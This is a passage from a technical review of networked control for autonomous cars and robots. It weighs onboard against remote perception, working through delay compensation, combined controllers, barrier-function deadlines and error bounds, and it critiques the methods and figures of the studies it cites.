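A remote delay of 15 milliseconds is optimistic. The fastest arrangement in the 5G measurements by Danek and colleagues took 216 milliseconds, more than ten periods of the simulated car. Xu and colleagues extend the controller to such delays.

Suppose the remote answer takes between n and n + 1 periods. The answer that arrives in period k then comes from the measurement taken in period k − n, while the onboard network has already processed a newer one. If the onboard input is ready first, the car uses it alone until the remote input arrives. It then switches to a weighted combination of the two,

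u_H[k] = α·u_E[k] + (1 − α)·u_C[k−n],

and keeps this until the next onboard input is ready. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the remote input replaces the onboard one completely. If the remote input arrives first within the period, the car uses that alone until the onboard input is ready and then combines them.

The augmented state now must contain the states of the last n periods as well as the previous inputs. For a car with two state variables and two inputs, it has 26 numbers when the delay is ten periods, compared with four in the basic design for the state and the old remote input.

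The printed gain matrix multiplies the old state, x[k−n], by a gain K_C to obtain the remote input. Xu and colleagues say they compute the gains with standard LQR methods, but these would normally give a different matrix. The car's next state depends only on its present state and the inputs, so with the usual choice of costs, the Riccati equation gives x[k−n] a gain of zero and puts all the weight on x[k]. The server does not have x[k], so the researchers must have taken an extra step that they do not explain.

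Using an old state as if it were the present one can make a good controller unstable. Suppose the lane-keeping car with a gain of 0.6 receives exact but old estimates:

x[k+1] = x[k] − 0.6·x[k−n].

This equation is stable if the gain is below 2cos(nπ/(2n + 1)). The limit is 2 for current estimates, 1 for estimates one step old, 0.62 for two steps, 0.45 for three and 0.15 for ten. With estimates three steps old, the car keeps correcting an offset it has already corrected, and it swings further to each side.

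### The stopping test

Xu and colleagues tested the extended controller on a simulated F1Tenth car that had to stop from an initial speed. They based the errors and delays on the smallest and largest Dist-YOLO networks from the GPU study. The smallest served as the onboard network and had an error of 42.53 per cent and a delay of 0.02 seconds on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots. The largest served as the remote network and had an error of 21.08 per cent and a delay of 0.1 seconds on a GeForce RTX 5060, a desktop graphics card. The researchers added another 0.1 seconds to the remote delay for the round trip over a 5G link.

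They simulated 500 runs of 1.5 seconds for each controller and compared the car's speed with its ideal course.

| Controller | Average tracking error | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard only | 113.57 | 44.44 |
| Remote only | 41.04 | 18.74 |
| Combined | 27.38 | 13.20 |

The combined controller's error was 33 per cent lower than the remote-only controller's and 76 per cent lower than the onboard-only controller's. These differences are too large to be due to chance, since the averages over 500 runs are uncertain by only about one unit for the combined and remote-only controllers.

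The tracking error is a questionable measure for this task, however. It is a root mean square error in which each deviation is divided by the ideal value at that moment. The ideal speed approaches zero as the car stops, so tiny deviations near the end count heavily. If the ideal speed is 2 metres per second and the car is driving at 1, the relative error is 0.5. If the ideal speed is 0.01 and the car is driving at 0.11, the relative error is 10. After squaring, the second deviation counts 400 times as much as the first, although the car has almost stopped. The ranking may therefore mainly show which controller brings the car most precisely to rest, rather than which one keeps it closest to the ideal values while it is moving fast.

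The delays also seem to be calculated rather than measured. The onboard network needs 9.8 billion operations per image, and the Jetson Nano can perform 472 billion per second, which gives the stated 0.02 seconds. The same calculation for the remote network, with 205 billion operations and 614 trillion per second, gives only 0.3 milliseconds instead of the stated 0.1 seconds. The 0.1 seconds may already include transmission over the link, in which case the total remote delay would be 0.1 seconds (five periods) instead of 0.2 seconds (ten periods). Neural networks seldom run at a processor's full rated speed, so measured delays would be longer than calculated ones.

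As in the first study, the errors are random factors with a stated mean of zero, and no network processed an image during the runs. The percentages come from testing the networks on recorded street scenes, which look very different from a small racing car's surroundings.

### When combining helps

The researchers then varied the delays and the error spreads to see which controller works best. They conclude that remote-only control is better for delays of up to 9 sampling periods and combined control for delays of more than 10, but their results support this in only one of four settings.

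| Onboard delay | Error spread, onboard and remote | Remote-only best | Combined best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 s | 0.3 and 0.2 | Up to 0.03 s (1 period) | From 0.04 s (2 periods) |
| 0.01 s | 0.7 and 0.3 | Up to 0.05 s (2 periods) | From 0.06 s (3 periods) |
| 0.01 s | 1.5 and 1.2 | Up to 0.19 s (9 periods) | From 0.20 s (10 periods) |
| 0.02 s | 0.5 and 0.2 | Never | From 0.02 s |

The crossover at 9 to 10 periods appears only with the largest errors. With a spread of 1.5, about a quarter of the onboard estimates would have the wrong sign, so a car left of the centre would seem to be on the right. With the smaller errors, combined control was already better after two or three periods, or at every delay tested. Another inconsistency is that the longest remote delay in the last setting is 0.62 seconds, or 31 periods, but the original table gives 25.

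Xu and colleagues add that the error spreads influence the choice, and a simple calculation shows how. Suppose the onboard estimate of a distance has a standard deviation of 0.6 metres and the remote one has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If the errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives the onboard estimate the weight

α = σ_C²/(σ_E² + σ_C²) = 0.04/(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.1.

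The average then has a standard deviation of 0.19 metres, hardly better than the remote estimate alone. If the remote estimate is old, and unknown movement since it was made adds an independent uncertainty of 0.6 metres, its standard deviation rises to 0.63 metres and the best α rises to 0.53. The weighted average then has a standard deviation of 0.44 metres, much better than either estimate alone. Combining therefore helps most when age has made the remote estimate about as uncertain as the onboard one. If the onboard estimate is very poor, the remote estimate takes longer to become as uncertain, which fits the late crossover in the third row of the table.

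In the first setting, with a remote delay of 0.02 seconds, remote-only control had a tracking error of 21.36 and combined control had 24.23. At 0.04 seconds, the remote-only error roughly doubled to 42.66, while the combined error rose only to 24.85. The best reason to combine the estimates may therefore be that doing so makes the controller less dependent on the remote link.

At short delays, combined control performs worse than remote-only control, partly because the car must use the onboard input whenever it is ready first, even if a better remote input will arrive a few milliseconds later. A controller that could ignore the onboard input could always do at least as well as remote-only control.

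Remote-only control may also become practical more often as servers improve. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) models total delay as a function of sensing rate, server speed, network delay and the task's safety requirements. It finds that a fast enough server can make up for the network delay and match or beat onboard computation in real-time decisions.

Xu and colleagues chose α by trial and error to minimise the tracking error, and the best value changed with the delays and the error spreads. They leave a formula for α to future work. Tuning gave the combined controller an advantage the other two lacked, but a single tuned number is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 27 versus 41. The greater difficulty is that wireless delay changes from moment to moment, whereas the tests used a fixed delay in each setting. An α tuned for a delay of five periods may work poorly for ten.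 The tests also left out lost data, which Zhu and colleagues name as a subject for later research.

### Switching and predicting

A controller can respond to a changing link by switching between the two sources instead of averaging them. Sharma and Srivastava propose Adaptive Control Placement, which chooses between a less accurate local controller and a more accurate cloud controller based on the current state of the network. The strategy needs no weight α, but it uses only one controller at a time, so it loses the accuracy gained by averaging.

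Prediction compensates more directly for the age of the remote estimate. *Optimal Control Selection over the Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2025) describes a server that receives the delayed state and a record of the inputs sent to the machine. The server runs a model of the machine forward from that state to estimate the current state. It then runs the model a few steps further, to cover the delay in sending its reply, and computes the input for that future state. The onboard controller compensates for its own, shorter delay in the same way.

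In the lane-keeping example, suppose the newest remote estimate is three steps old and gives an offset of 1 metre. If the car has since made corrections of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 metres towards the centre, its present offset should be 0.4 metres. The controller can then apply its usual gain to 0.4 metres, which avoids repeating the corrections. The weighted controller of Xu and colleagues applies a gain directly to the old state, without first accounting for the corrections made since.

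Errors in the model or the old estimate make the prediction less accurate. In the example, wind could have moved the car during the three steps, and any error in the first 1-metre estimate would remain. *Cloud-Assisted Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Finite-Duration Tasks* (2021) therefore treats the effect of the delay as uncertainty about the state from which the server's plan starts. It derives a bound on how far the real state can be from the predicted one, and uses this bound to tighten the plan's constraints and to decide how to combine the server's plan with one computed on the machine.

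## How late estimates change the safety guarantee

An error bound applies to the state at the moment the camera took the picture. By the time the controller uses the estimate, the car and its surroundings have moved, so the bound must grow with the estimate's age. A remote estimate that starts out more accurate than an onboard one can therefore be less accurate by the time the controller uses it.

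### Accuracy against age

Suppose an onboard network estimates the gap to the car ahead to within 1.5 metres, and its answer is 0.02 seconds old when the controller uses it. A remote network is accurate to within 0.5 metres, but its answer is 0.2 seconds old. The controller corrects both estimates for the expected movement, but it knows the relative speed only to within v metres per second. At the moment of use, the error bounds are

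- onboard: 1.5 + 0.02v,
- remote: 0.5 + 0.2v.

The two bounds are equal when v = 1/0.18, or about 5.6 metres per second. The remote estimate has the tighter bound below that speed, and the onboard estimate has the tighter bound above it. In the cruise-control example, the relative speed was uncertain by 3.36 metres per second, which gives a bound of 1.57 metres for the onboard estimate and 1.17 metres for the remote one. If the controller did not correct for movement, v would be the whole relative speed. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, the bounds would then be 1.9 metres onboard and 4.5 metres remote.

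These formulas leave out unexpected braking. If the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by only another 0.12 metres in 0.2 seconds, but by another 3 metres in one second.

The controller can also use both estimates. If both error bounds hold, the true gap lies in the overlap of the two intervals. With v = 3, an onboard estimate of 25 metres gives an interval of 23.44 to 26.56 metres, and a remote estimate of 26 metres gives 24.9 to 27.1 metres. The overlap, 24.9 to 26.56 metres, is narrower than either interval. If the intervals do not overlap, at least one bound has failed, so comparing them also serves as a simple runtime monitor. This method follows from the definition of an error bound, but the simulations of combined controllers used weighted averages and did not test it. If each interval contains the true gap with a probability of 90 per cent, the union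 bound implies only that the overlap contains it with a probability of at least 80 per cent.

A designer can also set a maximum age for estimates. *Scalable Edge-assisted Fusion and Path Prediction for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a limit of 300 milliseconds, the greatest age at which an emergency brake still works before the car reaches the path of crossing traffic. At 14 metres per second, the car travels about 4 metres in that time. In closed-loop tests, nearly all runs succeeded with delays of up to 280 milliseconds, but the success rate dropped sharply beyond 320 milliseconds.

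### How long a car can wait for an answer

A fixed limit on the wait for a server's answer may be too long near an obstacle and needlessly short on an empty road. *EnergyShield* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023) calculates a new deadline from the car's state before each request to the server. If no answer arrives by then, the onboard computer takes over.

The car must stay outside a circle of radius R around a stationary obstacle. Its barrier function is

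h = (σ cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)/R − 1/r,

where r is the distance to the obstacle's centre, ξ is the car's direction relative to the obstacle and σ is a constant between 0 and 1. The angle ξ is 0 when the car points directly away and 180 degrees when it points straight at the obstacle. With R = 4 metres and σ = 0.5, for example, h reaches zero at 4 metres if the car points away but already at 8 metres if it points at the obstacle.

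While the car waits for the server, it keeps its last control input. The safe waiting time, ν, is the solution of

√2 · L_h · ‖f(x, u)‖ · ν · e^(L_f·ν) = h(x).

Here ‖f(x, u)‖ is how fast the state is changing at the start of the wait, and L_h limits how much h can change for a given change in the state. The exponential accounts for how much the state's rate of change can vary during the wait, which L_f limits. The left side is an upper limit on how far h can fall in ν seconds, so the car is safe as long as this is less than the current h.

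With a sampling period of T seconds, the deadline in whole periods is

Δ_max = max(⌊ν/T⌋ − 1, 0),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The calculation subtracts one period because the perception network needs up to that long to compute the state. (The published formula leaves out the division by T, although ν is a time in seconds.)

For example, suppose √2 · L_h · ‖f‖ is 2 per second, L_f is 1 per second, and T is 20 milliseconds. If h = 0.2, then ν is 0.091 seconds, which contains four whole periods, so the car may wait for three periods. Closer to the obstacle, where h = 0.1, ν falls to 0.048 seconds and the car may wait for only one.

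Each request then proceeds as follows.

1. The onboard perception network computes the state in the last period before the request.
2. A safety filter, the "shield", corrects the control input if necessary. The car will hold this input while it waits.
3. The monitor computes Δ_max for this state and input.
4. If Δ_max is at least one period and the server will probably answer in time, the car sends its sensor data. Otherwise it runs the controller network itself.
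5. If the deadline passes without an answer, the onboard computer runs the networks and the shield keeps the car safe.

A poor forecast of the server's response time wastes energy but does not affect safety, because the car never waits beyond Δ_max.

The safety theorem assumes that the perception network gives the exact state, the obstacle stands still, the steering responds instantly and the onboard computer always finishes within one period. The first assumption is the most serious one here. A natural extension to an estimate with error bound η would be

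√2 · L_h · (‖f(x̂, u)‖ + L_f·η) · ν · e^(L_f·ν) = h(x̂) − L_h·η.

A less accurate onboard estimate gives the car less time to wait for a better one. In the example with h = 0.2, if L_h·η is 0.1, the right side halves and the deadline falls from three periods to at most one. This is an inference from the same proof, and Odema and colleagues did not test it.

### Energy savings and safety results

Odema and colleagues tested EnergyShield in CARLA on a 100-metre track with four pedestrians as obstacles. The large network was an object detector that took about 16 milliseconds per image on a car's computer. They ran each setting 35 times and compared the energy used with the energy needed to run the network on board for every image.

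With the shield on, the car used 24 per cent less energy if it sent a new request as soon as the last answer arrived, and about 54 per cent less if it always waited until the deadline. Waiting until the deadline saves more because the car processes fewer images, but the car also reacts to new information less often. Within 4 metres of an obstacle, neither policy saved much energy because the deadlines were too short, while beyond 20 metres they saved 33 and 67 per cent. When requests queued at the server for 50 milliseconds, the second policy's median energy use was 93 per cent of the onboard level, compared with 45 per cent on a fast link with hardly any queue.

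Without the shield, the car completed the track without a collision in 65.7 per cent of runs, or 22.9 per cent when the researchers shifted the obstacles at random. With the shield, it did so in every run. All computation ran on board in these tests, so they show that the shield works but do not test the waiting rule. The shield also received the obstacles' positions from the simulator, not from a perception network. The case for safe offloading therefore depends mainly on the theorem and its assumption that the state is known exactly.

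*SEO* (2023) applies a similar deadline to a car with several sensors. The networks needed for the safety guarantee form a critical group, and their outputs determine how long the car can offload or switch off the other networks. The paper reports energy savings of up to 89.9 per cent in simulation.

The calculation can also start from the server's response time and give the distance at which offloading is safe. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) does this with rules for safe following distances. The rules assume that the car ahead brakes hard while the following car accelerates for its whole response time and then brakes more gently. In simulation, the response time was 0.319 seconds on board and 0.450 seconds with a server, and switching back took 0.054 seconds.

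Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, and the rules use an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and braking of 8 for the car ahead and 4 for the follower. The required distance is then 34.7 metres with onboard computation and 38.8 metres with the server. Between 36.4 and 38.8 metres, the follower is in what Dehler and colleagues call a guarded state, where it still uses the server but starts running its onboard software at a low rate. Below 36.4 metres, it switches to onboard computation at once because it would not have time to do so safely later.

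In eight drives on public roads, the guarded state avoided an unnecessary switch seven times and prepared a necessary one six times. Four times, the situation became dangerous without the system entering the guarded state first. These drives offloaded path planning, not perception. The response times are 99th percentiles, so at ten cycles per second, about one response every ten seconds takes longer than the stated time. Dehler and colleagues consider this acceptable because the next cycle will probably be on time, but a worst-case guarantee would need a firm upper limit on the response time.

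### When the server is safer

In some conditions, remote inference kept a car within its safety margin more reliably than onboard inference. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, published in May 2026, studies emergency braking for a stationary obstacle. Braking succeeds if

detection delay + network delay + inference time < d/v − v/(2a),

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and a is the braking rate. The right side is the time budget derived earlier for runtime monitors. The detection delay runs from the moment the obstacle becomes visible until the network first recognises it, and a more accurate network usually recognises it sooner.

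The researchers simulated a car, a truck and a motorbike at 20, 40 and 60 miles per hour, with ten images per second. For each computer, they chose the most accurate version of the YOLO11 detector that it could run in less than 100 milliseconds.

| | Onboard | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Version of YOLO11 | Medium | Extra large |
| Detection score on a standard test | 51.5 | 54.7 |
| Inference time | 95 ms | 29 ms |
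| Network delay, typical | 0 | 22 ms |
| Total, typical | 95 ms | 51 ms |
| Total with a slow link | 95 ms | 84–94 ms |

With a typical link, vehicles using the remote network braked earlier and left more room in front of the obstacle. At 40 and 60 miles per hour, vehicles using the onboard network often stopped close to or inside the unsafe zone.

The faster response explains little of this advantage. A car at 60 miles per hour travels only 1.2 metres in the 44 milliseconds saved, but the remote network detected the obstacle almost 20 metres earlier. The onboard computer could have run the extra-large version if it had processed about eight images per second instead of ten, since that version takes 126 milliseconds per image, only 31 more than the medium one. The braking tests did not include this option, so they do not show that the larger network has to run on a server.

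Remote inference failed when a fast truck had to stop and the network link was slow. With the slowest 1 per cent of network delays, remote inference was unsafe for trucks even at 40 miles per hour. When other programs shared the processors, the remote system became unsafe at 60 miles per hour, and the onboard system became unsafe at both 40 and 60.

The network delays are also much shorter than the 172 milliseconds that Danek and colleagues calculated for sending a whole image over 5G. One likely reason is that the images here were only 20 kilobytes, compared with about 219 in that study. The researchers added measured delays to their own server instead of using a public cloud service, and they did not simulate lost data.

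*Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, a review by Ali, Manzoor and colleagues of research from 2012 to 2026, is more cautious. It concludes that fast safety-critical loops usually need a controller on the machine or on a nearby server, and that the cloud is most useful for long-range planning, learning and coordinating many machines. The braking study is partly consistent with this, because the program that operated the brakes ran on the vehicle.

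### Choosing among three controllers

A machine may have access to a simple onboard controller, a better one on a nearby edge server and the best one in a distant cloud. *Optimal Control Selection over the Edge-Cloud Continuum* (March 2025) gives a rule for choosing among them. Each controller sends a sequence of future inputs, computed for the state the machine is expected to be in when the sequence arrives. At every step, the machine compares the predicted performance of each sequence it has received, a new onboard sequence and the rest of its current plan. It then applies the first input of the best one.

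The paper proves that the state stays within a limited distance of the target that depends on the size of the disturbances, even if the remote controllers are poor or the link fails. The conditions for this guarantee concern the machine, the cost function and the onboard controller, which must be able to stabilise the machine by itself. The remote controllers can improve performance, but the stability guarantee does not depend on them.

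The researchers simulated a warehouse robot that had to drive around an obstacle. When 80 per cent of the packets from both servers were too late to use, the robot took 82 per cent of its inputs from its stored plan, 10 per cent from new cloud sequences, 6 per cent from the edge and 2 per cent from the onboard controller. Most stored plans had come from the cloud, which supplied 83 per cent of all inputs when these are included. A cloud controller can therefore be useful even when most of its packets arrive too late to use.

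The proof establishes stability, which does not guarantee safety, and it assumes that the robot measures its state exactly. The paper acknowledges that disturbances can push the robot into the obstacle even with a perfect link, and suggests tube model predictive control as a remedy. Perception error would add another problem, because the robot would compare the costs of plans that start from the wrong state.

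In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), a server ranks the robot's possible actions, and an onboard program without learned components rejects those that break fixed safety rules. If a ranking is too old, the robot ignores it and continues with the onboard check alone. A late or wrong ranking can therefore affect performance but not the safety check, though the check still relies on an accurate map of the free space around the robot. The researchers tested the method's closed-loop performance only in simulation.

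*Speculative Policy Orchestration* (Nguyen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) checks late answers against the robot's actual movement. The server sends a series of predicted states and actions, and the robot carries out each action only if the robot's current state is close enough to the predicted one. Otherwise it discards the rest, stops and requests a new series. With simulated delays of about 150 milliseconds, this method cut the time spent waiting for the network by more than 60 per cent compared with waiting for every answer. The permitted distance comes from experiments rather than a proof, so the check detects a mismatch but does not guarantee that the robot can stop safely.

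### One estimate or two

The table compares a network that runs entirely on board with a split network that has an early exit.

| | Onboard network | Split network |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates per period | One | Up to two, and the later one may come from an older image |
| Source of error | Sensor and network | The same, plus a less accurate early exit, compression and movement during the delay |
| Delay | Short and fairly constant | Short for the early exit, longer and variable for the remote answer |
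| Data loss | Rare | Packets may be late, incomplete or missing |
| Calibration must condition on | Surroundings and controller | The same, plus the exit used, the delay and any lost data |
| Fallback | Braking or a simpler controller | The early estimate, then braking |
| Existing guarantees | Worst-case safety for a given η, or a stated probability of safety | Safe deadlines or stability for an exactly known state, and simulations of combined estimates |

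The guarantees for onboard networks are also incomplete, but several of them connect perception error to the safety of the closed loop. Both Odema and colleagues and *Optimal Control Selection over the Edge-Cloud Continuum* allow for delay but assume that the state is known exactly. The simulations of the three-stage controller include both delay and perception error, but they do not prove safety.

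### Extending the four methods

Computed bounds, conformal intervals, tubes and barrier functions could be extended to a split network. The requirements below follow from existing proofs, but most of the extensions are inferences that still need to be proved and tested.

**Computed bounds.** If all data arrive, a split network is still a fixed formula, so a program can bound the early and final outputs separately. Compression adds a limited error at the split point, which the program must carry through the remaining layers. Lost packets are harder to include because a worst-case bound would have to cover every pattern of loss that the controller accepts. In the earlier VGG16 example, the output of layer 15 filled three packets, which gives eight possible patterns, and the output of layer 11 filled 12 packets, which gives 4,096. The bound would also have to grow with the age of the answer.

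**Conformal intervals.** Engineers can measure each calibration error when the controller uses the estimate, instead of when the camera takes the picture:

s = |x(time of use) − x̂|/σ.

The score then includes the effect of the delay, so no separate limit on relative speed is needed. However, the delays during calibration must be exchangeable with those in use, so a threshold calibrated on a fast link is not valid on a slow one.

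Even with representative delays, coverage can be good on average but poor for the most delayed answers. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a variant of conformal prediction that adapts the threshold to each input. A simpler remedy is to calibrate separately for short, medium and long delays. At 99.9 per cent coverage, each group needs at least 999 independent calibration points. If the controller uses both estimates, engineers can calibrate on the larger of the two scores, which gives joint coverage without the loss from the union bound.

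The lane-keeping car had an onboard error bound of 0.5 metres and disturbances of up to 0.05 metres per step. If a remote estimate is accurate to within 0.1 metres but five steps old, and the controller corrects it for the steering since then, its error bound is 0.1 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.35 metres. With a gain of 0.6, using this estimate instead of the onboard one reduces the tube's half-width from 0.58 metres to 0.43.

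If the link fails, the remote bound grows by 0.05 metres per step and reaches the onboard bound after three steps. From then on, the car relies on the onboard estimate, and the tube widens towards 0.58 metres again. A plan that must stay safe if the link fails at any time therefore needs the full 0.58 metres, unless the car can slow down or return to the middle of the lane before the tube widens. The remote estimate makes the car more accurate while the link works, but it reduces the margin needed to guarantee safety only if link failures are limited in length.

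**Barrier functions.** When an estimate arrives late, the filter must check the state the system will be in when the input takes effect. In the earlier example, the filter let the car close a gap of d metres at no more than d − 5 metres per second. Suppose a remote estimate from 0.2 seconds ago shows a gap of 9 metres, and the car has been closing at 4 metres per second since then. The gap is now about 8.2 metres, so the speed limit is 3.2 metres per second instead of 4. If the estimate was accurate to within 0.5 metres and the relative speed is uncertain by 1 metre per second, the margin is 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7 metres, and the limit falls to 2.5 metres per second.

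*Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) proves that a filter applied to the predicted state keeps the system safe if the prediction is exact, and notes that longer delays usually make predictions less accurate. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin, largest near the boundary of the safe set, to allow for prediction error. *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation* (2024) derives a bound on the error in the predicted state that results when the controller can only estimate the delay.

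Kiss and colleagues assume that the controller has the exact current state and only needs to predict forward from it. With a perception network, the prediction starts from an estimate that may already be wrong by η. If L bounds the rate at which nearby states move apart, this error can grow to η·e^(Lτ) after a delay of τ seconds. For L = 1 per second and τ = 0.2 seconds, an error of 0.5 metres can grow to 0.61 metres. The safety margin would have to cover this error as well as disturbances and uncertainty about the delay. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) may be a useful starting point because it proves safety for a controller that has limited inputs and uses only an estimate of the state.

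Two estimates give the filter two safety conditions. If both error bounds always hold, meeting either condition is sufficient for safety, so the filter can use whichever allows an input closer to the planned input. If the bounds hold only with a stated probability, this choice could favour the estimate whose error makes the situation look safer, so the guarantee must use the probability that both bounds hold.
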